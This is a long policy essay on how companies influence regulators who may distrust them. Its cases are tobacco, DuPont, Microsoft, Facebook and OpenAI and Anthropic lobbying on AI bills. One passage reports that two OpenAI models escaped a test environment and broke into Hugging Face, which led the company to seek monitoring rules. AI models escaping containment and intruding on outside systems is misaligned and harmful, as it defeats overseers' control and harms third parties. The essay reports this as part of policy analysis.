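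Smith makes a more damaging point about DuPont's technical claims. When the company opposed controls, it argued that effective substitutes for CFCs did not exist. When it supported a treaty, it said it could develop them, and when it wanted to keep selling CFCs, it said they were not ready for every use. DuPont's position is partly defensible because it had published findings in 1980 that several alternatives were technically possible, and it maintained that customers wouldn't pay for them. An alternative can be technically possible without being commercially viable, but a regulator who heard only one of these claims at a time could easily have been misled.

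Maxwell and Briscoe attribute the shift to DuPont's economic interests, the politics of the ozone hole, and the threat of stricter domestic rules. Most plausibly, the science determined when DuPont moved, and the prospect of substitutes made the move affordable. Legislators could act well without knowing DuPont's motives, because aircraft measurements had linked chlorine to the ozone hole, and the accuracy of those measurements did not depend on those motives.

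DuPont did not get everything it wanted afterwards. In 1990 Congress taxed the windfall from scarce CFCs. It also limited HCFCs, substitutes that still harmed ozone, despite DuPont's warnings that industry needed them. Electronics firms switched to water-based cleaning or stopped cleaning their circuit boards instead of waiting for DuPont's products. Falkner (2005) asks whether corporations came to dominate ozone policy. These defeats suggest that DuPont did not, though it helped make the treaty possible by conceding that substitutes were feasible.

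### Microsoft and facial recognition

Microsoft was selling facial recognition software when it called on governments to regulate the technology in 2018. It wanted safeguards rather than a halt. In January 2019, a researcher at Davos asked its president, Brad Smith, about a moratorium on police use, and he declined to support one, according to Biometric Update's *Duelling Washington State facial recognition bills spark regulation debate*. Legislators in Washington, Microsoft's home state, were then considering a moratorium backed by the American Civil Liberties Union. A Microsoft lawyer told them the moratorium would block beneficial uses.

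The next year, state senator Joe Nguyen, who was also a program manager at Microsoft, sponsored a bill closer to what the company wanted. *Microsoft Looms Over the Privacy Debate in Its Home State* describes a hearing at which one of Microsoft's policy directors praised the bill's sponsors while Nguyen sat among the legislators. The senate passed the bill 30 to 18 (Washington Senate Democrats, *Senate passes Nguyen bill to regulate facial recognition technology*, 2020), and the governor signed it at the end of March.

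Washington State's law set real conditions on facial recognition. According to ETCentric's *Washington Inks Facial Recognition Law Backed by Microsoft*, a government agency must give public notice, hold at least three community meetings and publish a report on civil liberties before using the technology. Police need a warrant or court order for ongoing surveillance, and vendors must let outsiders test their systems for accuracy and bias.

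The law also left Microsoft's market largely intact. It did not regulate private companies' use of facial recognition, limit sales to the police, or give people harmed by a violation a new right to sue. An agency could even use the software in decisions about housing or healthcare, as long as a trained person could overrule it. The testing clause may have been easier for a large vendor to meet than for a small one, but testing could also have exposed faults in Microsoft's own product, so the clause is weak evidence of a selfish motive.

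Biometric Update's *Washington State restricts facial recognition use with passage of Microsoft-backed law* notes that the ACLU and the state's association of sheriffs and police chiefs both opposed the bill, for essentially opposite reasons. A supporter could call this a sign of balance, but one would also expect it of a bill designed to keep a technology on sale while calming the public.

Reporters covered Nguyen's job at Microsoft before the vote. Several outlets later ran headlines saying that a Microsoft employee had written the law. They meant Nguyen, but a senator having a second job is different from a company drafting a bill for him. Still, Input's *A Microsoft employee penned Washington's sketchy facial recognition law* pointed out that when Brad Smith praised the law in a blog post, he mentioned the connection only near the end.

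The idea spread despite this criticism. Quartz's *Microsoft is shaping facial recognition bills across the US* found bills with nearly identical language in California, Maryland, Idaho and South Dakota. But a broader privacy bill that Microsoft and Nguyen both backed failed in the same session, when legislators could not agree on a final text, as Pozza and Garriott (2020) explain in *Recapping Washington State's Privacy and Facial Recognition Bills*.

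### Facebook's campaign for internet regulation

Facebook sold advertising, studied the effects of its own platforms and, from 2019, called for new internet rules. It also backed American Edge, an advocacy group that warned against losing technological leadership to China. Outsiders could see its lobbying and its advertisements, but it kept much of its research internal.

In early 2021, Facebook paid for messages in newsletters read by Washington's political staff while its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was due to testify before Congress. In *Facebook Launches P.R. Blitz Ahead of Zuckerberg Testimony*, the Tech Transparency Project counted 56 of these messages in ten newsletters over five weeks, and another 35 from American Edge. Facebook said in its messages that Congress had last passed comprehensive internet regulations in 1996 and that it was time to update them. Scholars at the Internet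 Governance Project called this history false because the 1996 law mainly reformed telecommunications.

The regulations Facebook supported would have required it to change little. A white paper it published in 2020 opposed making platforms liable for what users post and recommended regular public reports on how platforms enforce their rules, which Facebook already published. Zuckerberg also supported a bill on transparency in online political advertising, which he said in 2018 the company was already implementing. A company that asks for rules it already follows may sincerely think they are good, but its request provides almost no evidence of what it would give up.

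In 2021, Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, gave thousands of pages of internal documents to the press and the authorities. The Wall Street Journal began publishing articles based on them in September. The documents showed that Facebook had exempted prominent users from its rules and put engagement ahead of its consequences. A January 2021 research note, reported in CNN's *Internal Facebook documents revealed*, found that only a few of the categories for reporting hate speech in Afghanistan were available in Pashto, a major local language. In *Facebook internal documents show a company struggling to protect users*, Ortutay (2021) described a company losing control of its product.

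These documents showed how little the public would have learned from the proposed reports. Figures on how many posts a company removed would not have included its own researchers' findings about the effects of the posts that remained. The documents did not prove that Facebook's calls for regulation were insincere, since a company that knows its product causes harm might well want rules for the whole industry.

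Facebook continued the campaign after Haugen testified to the Senate in October. Media Matters' *Amid public debate about Facebook and its harms* estimated that the company spent at least $10 million on advertising around that time. Most of the spending it traced was for advertisements on television and outside websites, and many of these advertisements promoted products. At least 129 advertisements on Facebook's own platforms, worth at least $300,000, called for regulation.

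Facebook failed to convince the lawmakers it most needed to persuade. At the hearing shown in CNN's *Facebook Whistleblower Testifies Before Senate* (2021), the Republican senator John Thune said that Congress should encourage technology workers like Haugen to speak up about questionable practices. His response is more telling than the hostility of Media Matters and the Tech Transparency Project, because both groups are critics of Facebook, while his party is usually wary of regulation.

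It is harder to say whether Facebook lost influence as well as trust. Media Matters complained that nobody could tell exactly what regulation the company supported, and without a specific request there is no way to measure whether it succeeded. Vox later cited Meta, as the company is now called, as an example of a firm that says it is eager for rules but refuses to change its business. Vox also argued that technology companies support limited measures to prevent bolder ones. If that was Facebook's aim, a long stalemate may have suited it nearly as well as a new law.

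### What separated the four cases

| Case | What outsiders could not see | Most costly step | Effect on policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | What company scientists knew and how the research served publicity | Research grants, which also served publicity | Helped delay restrictions |
| DuPont | How managers weighed science against profit | Ending CFC production | Helped secure a treaty, then lost on HCFCs |
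| Microsoft | Little about its roles | Accepting outside tests | Won one law and lost another |
| Facebook | Its research on harms | Advertising | Unclear |

Concealment did the most lasting damage to trust. When the tobacco papers came out, they cast doubt on everything the industry had said about research, including statements that may have been honest. According to a lawyer who represented the industry, many executives in 1953 expected the cancer claims to prove false. That belief was no longer a defence by the 1960s. Microsoft suffered no comparable loss of trust, because people who disliked its position already knew what it sold and who its employees were.

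However, openness about its interests did not make a company's advice sound. DuPont's CFC business was public knowledge, yet its claims about substitutes still shifted with its policy. Openness did let critics object at the time rather than decades later.

Of the four, only DuPont's step plainly meant giving up a product. The sacrifice was smaller than it looked, because CFCs made up only about 2% of the company's sales and it hoped to replace them with something more profitable. As a costly signal, the phase-out proved that DuPont expected CFCs to have a poor future, but not that it cared about ozone. It was still useful to governments because DuPont, whatever its motive, had in effect told its customers to prepare for substitutes.

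Promises to stop were worth much less. In 1954 a Philip Morris vice president, George Weissman, promised that the company would "stop business tomorrow" if it had any knowledge that it was selling something harmful. DuPont made a similar promise in 1975. Neither company said what evidence would be enough or let anyone else decide. Philip Morris went on selling cigarettes. DuPont took 13 years to announce a phase-out of CFCs and was still making some in 1995, saying the US government had asked it to. Smith considers DuPont's promise broken.

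Losing trust reduced companies' influence less than one might expect. Tobacco companies kept their access to officials who needed their expertise, and it took lawsuits to close their research council. DuPont, by contrast, improved its standing with Congress and government agencies by phasing out CFCs, but Congress then overruled it on HCFCs. Trust and influence can therefore move in opposite directions, at least for a while, because legislators also respond to public pressure and to what they can get from others.

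In *Smokescreen*, Hiscott (2025) compares AI companies with tobacco companies because both fund much of the research on their own products and may profit from doubt about the harm. She acknowledges that the comparison is limited because some AI leaders draw attention to the risks. DuPont after 1986 is closer in that respect, but it planned to replace the product it warned about, while AI developers are still improving and selling theirs.

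### Why famous cases mislead

Cases like these are probably a poor guide to how often companies deceive the public, because many of them are famous for the scandal. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 100 companies combine these roles and 10 of them hide evidence of harm. If 8 of those 10 become notorious and only 2 of the other 90 attract much attention, then 80% of the famous cases involve concealment, compared with 10% of all the companies. Few historians study the arrangements that succeed. For example, the Health Effects Institute, which carmakers and the US government jointly fund to study air pollution, is much less famous than the tobacco committee.

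The surviving evidence is also uneven. Lawyers suing the tobacco companies could demand internal papers, and Haugen chose which documents to copy. Maxwell and Briscoe relied partly on DuPont officials who volunteered their time and had an interest in how the story was told. A less cooperative company might have left no such account. Other companies may have hidden worse things than Facebook did and never employed anyone willing to reveal them. The true rate of concealment could be higher or lower than the famous cases suggest.

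## Can a company influence officials who do not trust it?

A company can influence officials without convincing them of anything. Officials who think a company is selfish may still use a clause it drafted, answer its objections because a court might require an answer, or spend time on the problem it wants them to discuss. Tobacco companies kept working with health officials after 1964 partly because the officials needed what the companies knew.

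### Lobbying as help for allies

Lobbyists spend most of their effort on legislators who already agree with them. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, pointed out that this fits neither of the explanations political scientists had mostly given for lobbying. One was exchange, in which interest groups trade campaign money for votes, and the other was persuasion, in which lobbyists change what legislators believe. Lobbyists who wanted to buy or change votes would concentrate on undecided legislators. Campaign contributions are also surprisingly small for an exchange. One study estimated that farm groups bought votes on a 1985 farm bill by adding about $180 to their contributions. Legislators even seek out think tanks that have no money to offer.

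Hall and Deardorff argued that most lobbying is a subsidy. Legislators care about more issues than they have time to work on, and a lobbyist can supply research, news of what other legislators plan to do, and labour such as drafting an amendment or a speech. This help lets legislators do more about one of their existing goals without changing those goals. One senator said lobbyists could explain in half an hour what would take hours to learn by reading.

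Suppose a legislator's staff work 100 hours a week and spend 10 of them on AI. A company does 10 hours of work that the staff would otherwise have done. If they divide the saved time in the usual way, AI gets one more hour and other issues get nine. An office that spends half its time on AI would give it five more hours, so the company gains more by helping its most committed allies. It gains even more if it helps only when the office also works on AI. If the company matches every hour the first office spends on AI, the usual 10 hours produce 20 hours of work, and the office may move staff from other issues as well. Hall and Deardorff think most lobbying resembles this matching arrangement.

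Trust matters less in Hall and Deardorff's account because a lobbyist has little reason to mislead a legislator who wants the same result. The legislator needs to know what the company wants, but doesn't have to think it is public-spirited. Hall and Deardorff say this is seldom difficult, since most groups have publicly committed to their positions. It may be harder with an AI company whose motives are in dispute.

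Allies can also agree on a goal but not on the details. A legislator and a company may both want a law on testing AI models but disagree about which models it should cover. Hall and Deardorff accept that deception may become a problem again in such cases. A legislator who welcomes a company's draft still has to check who would benefit from its definitions.

In their view, lobbyists try to change minds directly only when a legislator has weak preferences, a public vote is likely and the result is in doubt. Even then, a company that undecided legislators distrust can work through its allies. It can count votes, find out what worries the undecided legislators and pass this on to an allied legislator, who makes the case to them. Because they may never hear from the company itself, studies that compare legislators' votes with their lobbying contacts underestimate how much lobbying matters.

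A company may also influence its opponents by mobilizing their constituents. Legislators who suddenly face voters on the other side of an issue may not change their votes, but they may try to avoid blame by working less hard for their cause.

Hall and Deardorff's theory explains patterns that other researchers had already found, and they offered further predictions for others to test. The theory doesn't show how much lobbying changes the law, but it suggests that lobbying can distort policy without any legislator acting corruptly, because causes whose supporters can pay for help get the most of it.

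Companies can use the same method to influence officials outside the legislature. Hall and Miler later argued that lobbyists subsidise legislators who challenge the decisions of government agencies. Because such challenges take effort, an agency can infer that ignoring them could lead to an investigation or sanctions. An official who distrusts a company may therefore still have to answer to a legislator who agrees with it. Judge-Lord found in *Policy Influence* that groups lobbying an agency succeed more often when they mobilise more members of Congress, and that members side disproportionately with business-led coalitions. But legislators may prefer to join coalitions that were going to win anyway, so the higher success rate doesn't prove that their support made the difference.

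### Agendas, access and technical help

A company can set the agenda even when officials reject its proposal. Suppose a company proposes that a safety law cover only models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Its opponents distrust the figure and win a lower one. The company has still shaped the law, which regulates models by computing power rather than by how people use them.

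Several of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed worried that AI companies were influencing officials through their voluntary safety policies. A voluntary policy gives legislators a model for a law, and adjusting a model is easier than inventing one. This saves time if the policy is good, but legislators who are busy adjusting it may not notice if it omits an important risk.

Access gives a company repeated chances to offer help and learn what officials are planning. One interviewee said elected officials more or less have to meet lobbyists because refusing looks like a snub. Industry also has many more lobbyists than other groups do. Industry organisations had hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023, according to a count cited by Wei and colleagues.

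Officials who depend on a company for technical help may use that help warily. A former congressional staffer described a hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials who had worked on preventing cybercrime. They mixed helpful information with points that suited the company. The staffer evidently knew this, but knowing that information is biased doesn't make it easy to separate the useful parts. According to the interviews, companies also prefer to argue about technical details, because they have far more data than officials do. An official who doubts a company's data may be unable to produce better figures.

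### How agencies respond to business comments

American agencies have to listen to companies they may distrust. Before issuing a rule, an agency normally publishes a proposal, invites written comments from anyone and considers them. *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments* (2025), in the Yale Law Journal, explains that courts have for decades required agencies to respond to comments and that the Supreme Court now treats this as a procedural duty.

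This duty gives companies a reason to write long comments even if they don't expect to persuade the agency. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) describes research which found that well-resourced groups submit massive comments, apparently to prepare for later lawsuits. An agency may then respond to an argument that none of its staff believe, because ignoring it could lose the agency the case.

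Several studies suggest that business has more influence over rules than other commenters do. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) analysed over 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. Only business commenters had an important influence on the final rules, and their influence grew as their share of the comments rose. *Influence and the Administrative Process* (Haeder and Yackee, 2015) examined more than 1,500 regulations that the White House budget office had reviewed. Rules were more likely to change during the review when only business groups had lobbied, but not when only public interest groups had.

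Businesses may influence officials partly because they participate more than other groups. The Regulatory Review's *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms* summarises a study by Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters of 90 Environmental Protection Agency proceedings on toxic substances. Regulated firms submitted the vast majority of the detailed comments and dominated the informal meetings with officials.

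Agencies also seem to prefer comments they can use. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey by Rachel Topazian and colleagues in which 115 former EPA regulators said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. This preference favours companies with good data, whatever officials think of their motives. But the regulators were describing themselves and may not have acted on this preference, just as the Dutch psychiatrists didn't seem to act on their stated doubts about industry funding.

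The fact that an agency cites a comment is poor evidence that the comment had any effect. Alexander Love studied 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found, as Tran and colleagues report, that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments that they rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that they do this to protect their rules in court while keeping their freedom to decide. A company might therefore mistake such citations for a sign of influence.

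A comment's influence also depends on what it asks for. In *When Will They Listen?*, Shapiro found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues that commenters raised about rules with large economic effects. Requests for clearer wording led to changes more than half the time, significantly more often than requests for substantive changes. A clarification may still matter a lot to a company if it settles whether a rule covers its product, and if it corrects a real mistake, the company has influenced the rule without capturing the regulator.

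Allies can help a company that officials distrust. The Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy* describes Maraam Dwidar's finding that agencies respond more to coalitions of different kinds of organisations. Such a coalition may reassure officials that a proposal doesn't serve only one interest, or it may just supply better arguments.

These studies differ on how much influence comments have. Tran and colleagues note that some early research found little evidence of a business advantage, and that large computer-based studies find at best weak links between what commenters request and what final rules contain. None of the studies described here separates the effect of an official's trust in a company from the effects of its comment's quality or the threat of a lawsuit, so businesses could have more influence even if officials trust them less.

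### What commenters on AI policy cite

Tran and colleagues studied the evidence that companies and others give agencies about AI. They collected comments on 40 federal dockets, which are files for a proposed rule or a request for information. The dockets came from ten agencies, and each docket had led to a government response such as a report or guidance. Removing duplicates from mass campaigns and comments shorter than two pages left 2,664 of the original 13,698 comments. They used a language model to extract the citations, checked its accuracy against comments they had marked by hand, and sorted the cited sources into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites.

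The table compares each group with businesses for comments of equal length. The last column shows how many of the research articles by people from the commenter's own organisation were preprints, papers that had not yet passed peer review.

| Commenter | All citations, relative to business | Research articles, relative to business | Own research cited as preprints |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Business | 1.0 | 1.0 | 64% |
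| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 | 1.1 | 29% |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 | 19% |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 | 3.4 | 49% |
| Universities | 2.4 | About 8 | 39% |
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 | Not reported |

A business comment of typical length had about four citations, while a university comment had nearly ten. Businesses cited websites far more than research. Trade associations, which often represent the same businesses, cited research at about the same rate as businesses did but legal sources more than three times as often. Tran and colleagues suggest that firms write informally and leave the legal argument to their associations.

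About half of business comments contained a self-citation, including links to the company's own website, but this did not differ reliably from other groups. The researchers had expected businesses to cite themselves more than others did, as an earlier study of public health comments had found. Thirty-eight of the 779 commenters in this part of the analysis produced 55% of all self-citations. They were 13 civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations.

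Preprints made up 42% of all citations to research articles, and no group cited them reliably more than another. A difference appeared only when commenters cited their own research, where 75 of the 117 citations by businesses were to preprints. Tran and colleagues present this as a pattern for further study, and the figures for trade associations and government bodies rest on only seven and 27 citations. The researchers also say in their discussion that businesses cite their own research most often, but by their figures it made up 40% of the research works cited by universities and 16% of those cited by businesses.

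When a company cites its own unreviewed paper, the agency may be relying on the company for both the argument and the evidence, so officials have a reason to look for an outside check. The same applies to a campaign group that cites its own unreviewed work. A preprint may still be sound, and 44% of the preprints that commenters cited later passed peer review.

These results don't support the idea that businesses overwhelm AI regulators with technical literature in public comments. Businesses may still have influence, since they can also use private meetings, testimony and the press. Those that call for evidence-based policy but cite little evidence invite the suspicion, voiced by Tran and colleagues, that they want to delay regulation.

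Counting citations may also make companies look less informative than they are. A company that explains how its own product works may have nothing to cite. The website category covers technical reports as well as blog posts, so a detailed safety report on a developer's website could count as an informal source. The business group includes every kind of firm that wrote to these agencies, so its average may not describe the few companies that build the most capable models.

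### Honest brokers and issue advocates

Tran and colleagues interpret their results using the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr.'s 2007 distinction between issue advocates and honest brokers. An issue advocate uses evidence to narrow the choice to a preferred policy, while an honest broker sets out a wider range of policies and what is known about each. Pielke also described a science arbiter, who answers factual questions and leaves the choice to others.

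Suppose a legislator asks how to make AI models safer. An issue advocate might argue for mandatory outside testing. An honest broker would also explain licensing, legal liability and leaving safety to the companies, with the evidence for and against each option. A science arbiter would say how reliably current tests detect a dangerous ability. All three might be honest and accurate, though even an honest broker may misjudge the evidence.

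Tran and colleagues describe civil society groups as honest brokers because these groups cited many sources of every kind. They compare universities and government bodies to science arbiters, and call businesses issue advocates because businesses relied more on their own status and experience than on outside evidence. "Issue advocate" is a plausible label for companies with money at stake, but citation counts are weak support for any of the three labels. A campaign group could cite 50 papers that all favour one policy, and a company could describe four options without citing anything.

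The researchers acknowledge this problem. They did not record which policies the commenters supported or how they used each citation, so their counts show at most who had the material to widen the debate. They also did not measure whether officials read the sources, believed them or changed anything because of them. Many of the dockets have not led to a regulation, so there is often no final rule to compare with the comments.

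Pielke's distinction is more useful for judging one piece of advice at a time. A company that sells AI can act as an honest broker on a question if it describes options that would hurt it as fairly as those that would help it. Officials can check this by asking a rival or a critic which options the company left out, without deciding whether the company is good.

### What experts and news reports reveal

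Wei and colleagues held their 17 interviews on American AI policy in January and February 2024, when no US law aimed at general-purpose AI was yet in force, so the results describe an early stage of the debate. The table shows ten of the 15 channels they studied. The last column adds a judgement, which was not part of their study, about whether each channel could work on an official who distrusts the company.

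| Channel | What companies do | Interviews | Works without trust? |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer debate towards some problems or solutions | 15 | Yes |
| Advocacy | Meet officials, testify and hold events | 13 | Partly |
| Academic capture | Influence researchers whom officials consult | 10 | If officials trust the researchers |
| Information management | Withhold or select information | 9 | If officials have no other source |
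| Status | Benefit from prestige and technical reputation | 7 | Partly |
| Media capture | Influence journalists | 7 | If officials trust the coverage |
| Donations and gifts | Give money or favours | 4 | Yes |
| Procedural obstruction | Delay official or technical work | 1 | Yes |
| Information overload | Send more than officials can assess | 1 | Yes |
| Private threats | Threaten lawsuits or bad publicity | 0 | Yes |

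The channel of influence that experts mentioned most often doesn't require officials' trust, though the number of mentions doesn't measure effect. Wei and colleagues chose the experts partly because they were easy to reach, and showed them a list of channels, which may have prompted some answers. None of the experts worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. One was a congressional staffer and another was a former one, while most of the others observed policymaking from universities, think tanks and campaign groups. Asking experts can reveal private tactics that leave no record, but these experts may have reason to suspect industry.

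Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy, though many worried about corporate influence. Capture requires a policy that harms the public, so evidence of lobbying tactics isn't enough to prove it.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked for similar tactics in 100 news articles. They defined 27 mechanisms of capture, from bribery and lobbying to hyping a technology or complaining that rules are unfair, and found 249 instances. The most common types involved influencing public debate and evading or misinterpreting existing laws. About half of the articles also contained an argument used to justify capture, most often that regulation stifles innovation.

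The total depends heavily on how the researchers chose the articles. They collected 25 through a private discussion forum and drew the other 75 from Reuters coverage around three international AI summits and the negotiations over the European Union's AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the forum articles but only 3% of the Reuters ones. Journalists can't report most private meetings and are more likely to cover a lawsuit than a routine conversation, so neither figure shows how common lobbying is.

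Two researchers coded each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, agreed on at least one for another 44 and had none in common for 35. They then settled their differences by discussion. Discussion can correct mistakes, but the low initial agreement suggests that another team might have reached a different total.

Some of the mechanisms also have innocent explanations. When a government repeats an industry argument about competitiveness, the company may have persuaded it, or the two may already have agreed. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs or to link the mechanisms to regulatory outcomes, yet they conclude that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency. Their catalogue is useful for deciding what to investigate, but it can't support that conclusion.

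### When distrust limits influence

Distrust weakens a company's influence most when officials must rely on its word, as with claims about a model that nobody outside the company has tested, and the company can offer nothing else they need. Officials who distrust a company can still use a draft clause it wrote.

Dishonesty can also prevent a company from helping its allies. Hall and Deardorff write that lying can ruin a lobbyist in Congress, and that milder deception can lead to a loss of access. Legislators who repeat a company's figures in a speech risk their own reputations if the figures are false. An ally can more easily tolerate a company that is open about wanting to make money than one that supplies bad information.

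Public distrust of a company may also extend to its allies in office, if voters or rivals hold the connection against them. In Washington State, critics of a senator's facial recognition bill could easily point to his job at Microsoft, yet the bill passed. A legislator in a closer contest might have decided that the company's help was not worth the embarrassment.

Losing officials' trust probably makes it harder for a company to persuade them, but does much less to stop it from helping allies, setting agendas or preparing lawsuits. Nobody has measured how large either effect is. If this is right, distrust hurts small organisations more than large companies. A research group with little money depends on its reputation for accuracy, whereas a large company that loses its reputation can still pay for lawyers, researchers and lobbyists.

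## Has AI companies' lobbying matched their public statements?

OpenAI and Anthropic have often asked for stronger rules in general than they would accept in a particular bill. In 2023 the heads of both companies told the US Senate that the government should check powerful AI models before release. By 2025 neither company was pressing for that, and in 2026 both called for mandatory safety rules again.

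A company that reverses its position may have been insincere, may have changed its mind, or may have applied the same beliefs to a different bill or political situation. Public letters and testimony show when a position changed but rarely why.

### OpenAI's call for licences

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that the United States should create an agency to license AI models above a certain level of capability. The agency would set safety standards and could withdraw the licence of a company that broke them.

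A month later, Time magazine published a paper that OpenAI had sent to European officials in September 2022, while the EU was drafting its AI Act. OpenAI argued that GPT-3, which it was then selling, was not a high-risk system in itself, although people could use it in high-risk ways. The draft placed much heavier duties on high-risk systems. The version that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat general-purpose models as inherently high-risk.

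OpenAI told Time that officials had asked for its comments, and that the bill and the technology had both changed since. The paper partly supports this reply, because it predated the testimony by eight months and discussed a weaker model than GPT-4. But eight days after testifying, Altman said in London that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act. He withdrew the threat within days.

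A company can want licences for future models and light rules for current ones, either because it thinks only future models will be dangerous or because a rule that applies later places no burden on it now. The European episode is consistent with either reason.

### OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047

California's SB 1047 would have imposed duties much sooner. State senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill, which would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. It did not require a licence, so it was less demanding than Altman's proposal.

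OpenAI opposed the bill on 21 August 2024 in a letter to Wiener, *Senate Bill 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, argued that chemical, biological and nuclear risks were national security matters for federal agencies to handle. He wrote that states that tried to do the same work would compete for scarce experts, and that companies might leave California. He accepted that states could regulate narrower problems, such as deepfakes and bias in hiring. Wiener replied that he too would prefer Congress to act but doubted that it would.

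Altman had asked for a federal agency, so Kwon's objection to a state law did not contradict him. But if Kwon's only objection was that a state was making the rules, OpenAI should have welcomed similar rules from Congress. In the letter, Kwon named three federal bills that OpenAI supported, which would have backed the government's AI Safety Institute, widened access to research resources, and funded AI education. None would have required licenses for AI models. The letter did not mention the licensing framework proposed in September 2023 by Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the subcommittee that heard Altman.

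In a public letter, former OpenAI employees Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders accused OpenAI CEO Sam Altman of calling for regulation and then opposing it once there was an actual bill. OpenAI said they had misrepresented its position. The letter weakens the claim that OpenAI objected only to regulation by a state, though it doesn't prove insincerity.

### The turn towards lighter rules in 2025

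Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era* (2025) reported that by March 2025 leading AI companies had stopped pleading for regulation and were describing the policies they needed to grow and beat China. In May, Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before a model's release would be disastrous for American leadership. He preferred a single, light-touch federal framework.

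Altman said that as he had learned more about how the world works, he had become more afraid of regulation going too far. This may be true, but advances in AI can't explain the change, because he had originally argued that more capable models needed licences, and models were more capable in 2025 than in 2023. The clearest difference was that the Trump administration, which wanted fewer rules, had taken office in January 2025. Altman may have honestly changed his mind after the change of government, but the timing makes political calculation at least as likely.

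That summer Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, wrote that the company supported "a strong, national approach" and would take direction from Congress. In *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*, Forlini (2026) reads this as a strong hint that OpenAI favoured the moratorium, though Lehane did not explicitly endorse it.

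In August 2025, Chris Lehane of OpenAI wrote to California's governor, Gavin Newsom. In the letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), he asked the state to treat developers as complying with its rules if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. He did not name SB 53, the transparency bill then before the legislature. OpenAI's agreements with American officials were voluntary, so under this proposal a company could have satisfied a compulsory state law by joining a voluntary federal scheme. In a post published with the letter, OpenAI (2025) warned that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without making AI safer.

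### OpenAI's return to regulation in 2026

OpenAI's position was still mixed in early 2026. According to a WIRED report reposted by SoylentNews, the company testified for an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would have limited developers' liability for disasters. A developer whose model contributed to 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage would not have been liable if it had published the required safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. Axios' *Reimagining government + business + AI* (2026) paraphrases Lehane as saying in May that AI companies needed light regulation.

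In June, OpenAI (2026) published a policy agenda supporting SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and another Illinois bill, SB 315. SB 315 requires annual independent audits, as *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026) explains. OpenAI still wanted federal law to override state rules on the same risks, but only once Congress had passed a comprehensive framework.

OpenAI went further in August, when it asked California to strengthen SB 53. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that two of the company's models had escaped a test environment in July and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident although SB 53 did not require it to. It wanted developers to monitor models for such behaviour during training and evaluation.

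OpenAI's change of mind is easier to believe in this case because the company asked for regulation after a specific failure that the regulation would address. In September, Lehane (2026) endorsed four more California bills in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* and admitted that OpenAI had not previously supported some of them. He attributed the change to a recent jump in capabilities. He was less candid about SB 53, writing that OpenAI "has supported" the bill without mentioning that the company had lobbied against it in 2025, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

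But OpenAI's June agenda came before the July hack, so the hack cannot explain the whole change. Public hostility to AI was rising, and the company was preparing to sell shares. Darren Kimura, who heads a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the proposed rules could both protect OpenAI from newer competitors and be necessary for safety. The protection would be limited at first, because SB 53's main duties fall on developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. OpenAI had already begun paying for stronger monitoring, so a law would impose that cost on large rivals that had not.

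OpenAI's support for California's chatbot safety bill, SB 1119, shows why a public endorsement reveals little about private bargaining. OpenAI's letter to Newsom, *Senate Bill 1119 (Padilla, Wicks, Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), strongly supported the bill. Forlini's unnamed sources say the company's negotiations with the bill's authors sometimes became heated, but the article doesn't say which clauses were in dispute, so OpenAI might have been trying to weaken the bill or to make it workable.

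### Anthropic's two letters on SB 1047

In July 2023, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei recommended to the Senate a testing and auditing regime that would cover models during training and require them to meet safety standards before release. A year later, Anthropic objected to parts of SB 1047 that would have given California some of the power to impose such requirements.

In its first letter, sent in July 2024, Anthropic offered to support the bill if legislators amended it. The company wanted California to hold developers responsible for catastrophes they caused instead of deciding in advance how developers should prevent them. The draft would have let the state seek large penalties from a developer with poor safeguards before any harm occurred, and it would have created a new agency to oversee frontier models. Anthropic argued that AI safety was too young a field for fixed standards. It said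 its leaders had spent months writing its own safety policy, yet applying that policy to a product launch had revealed many ambiguities.

In August, legislators accepted much of what Anthropic had asked for. They removed the new agency and barred the attorney general from seeking penalties for negligent safety practices unless harm had occurred or was imminent. They also replaced a duty to provide "reasonable assurance" against catastrophe with a duty to take reasonable care. By critics' count, the changes fully met five of Anthropic's requests, partly met three and did not meet one.

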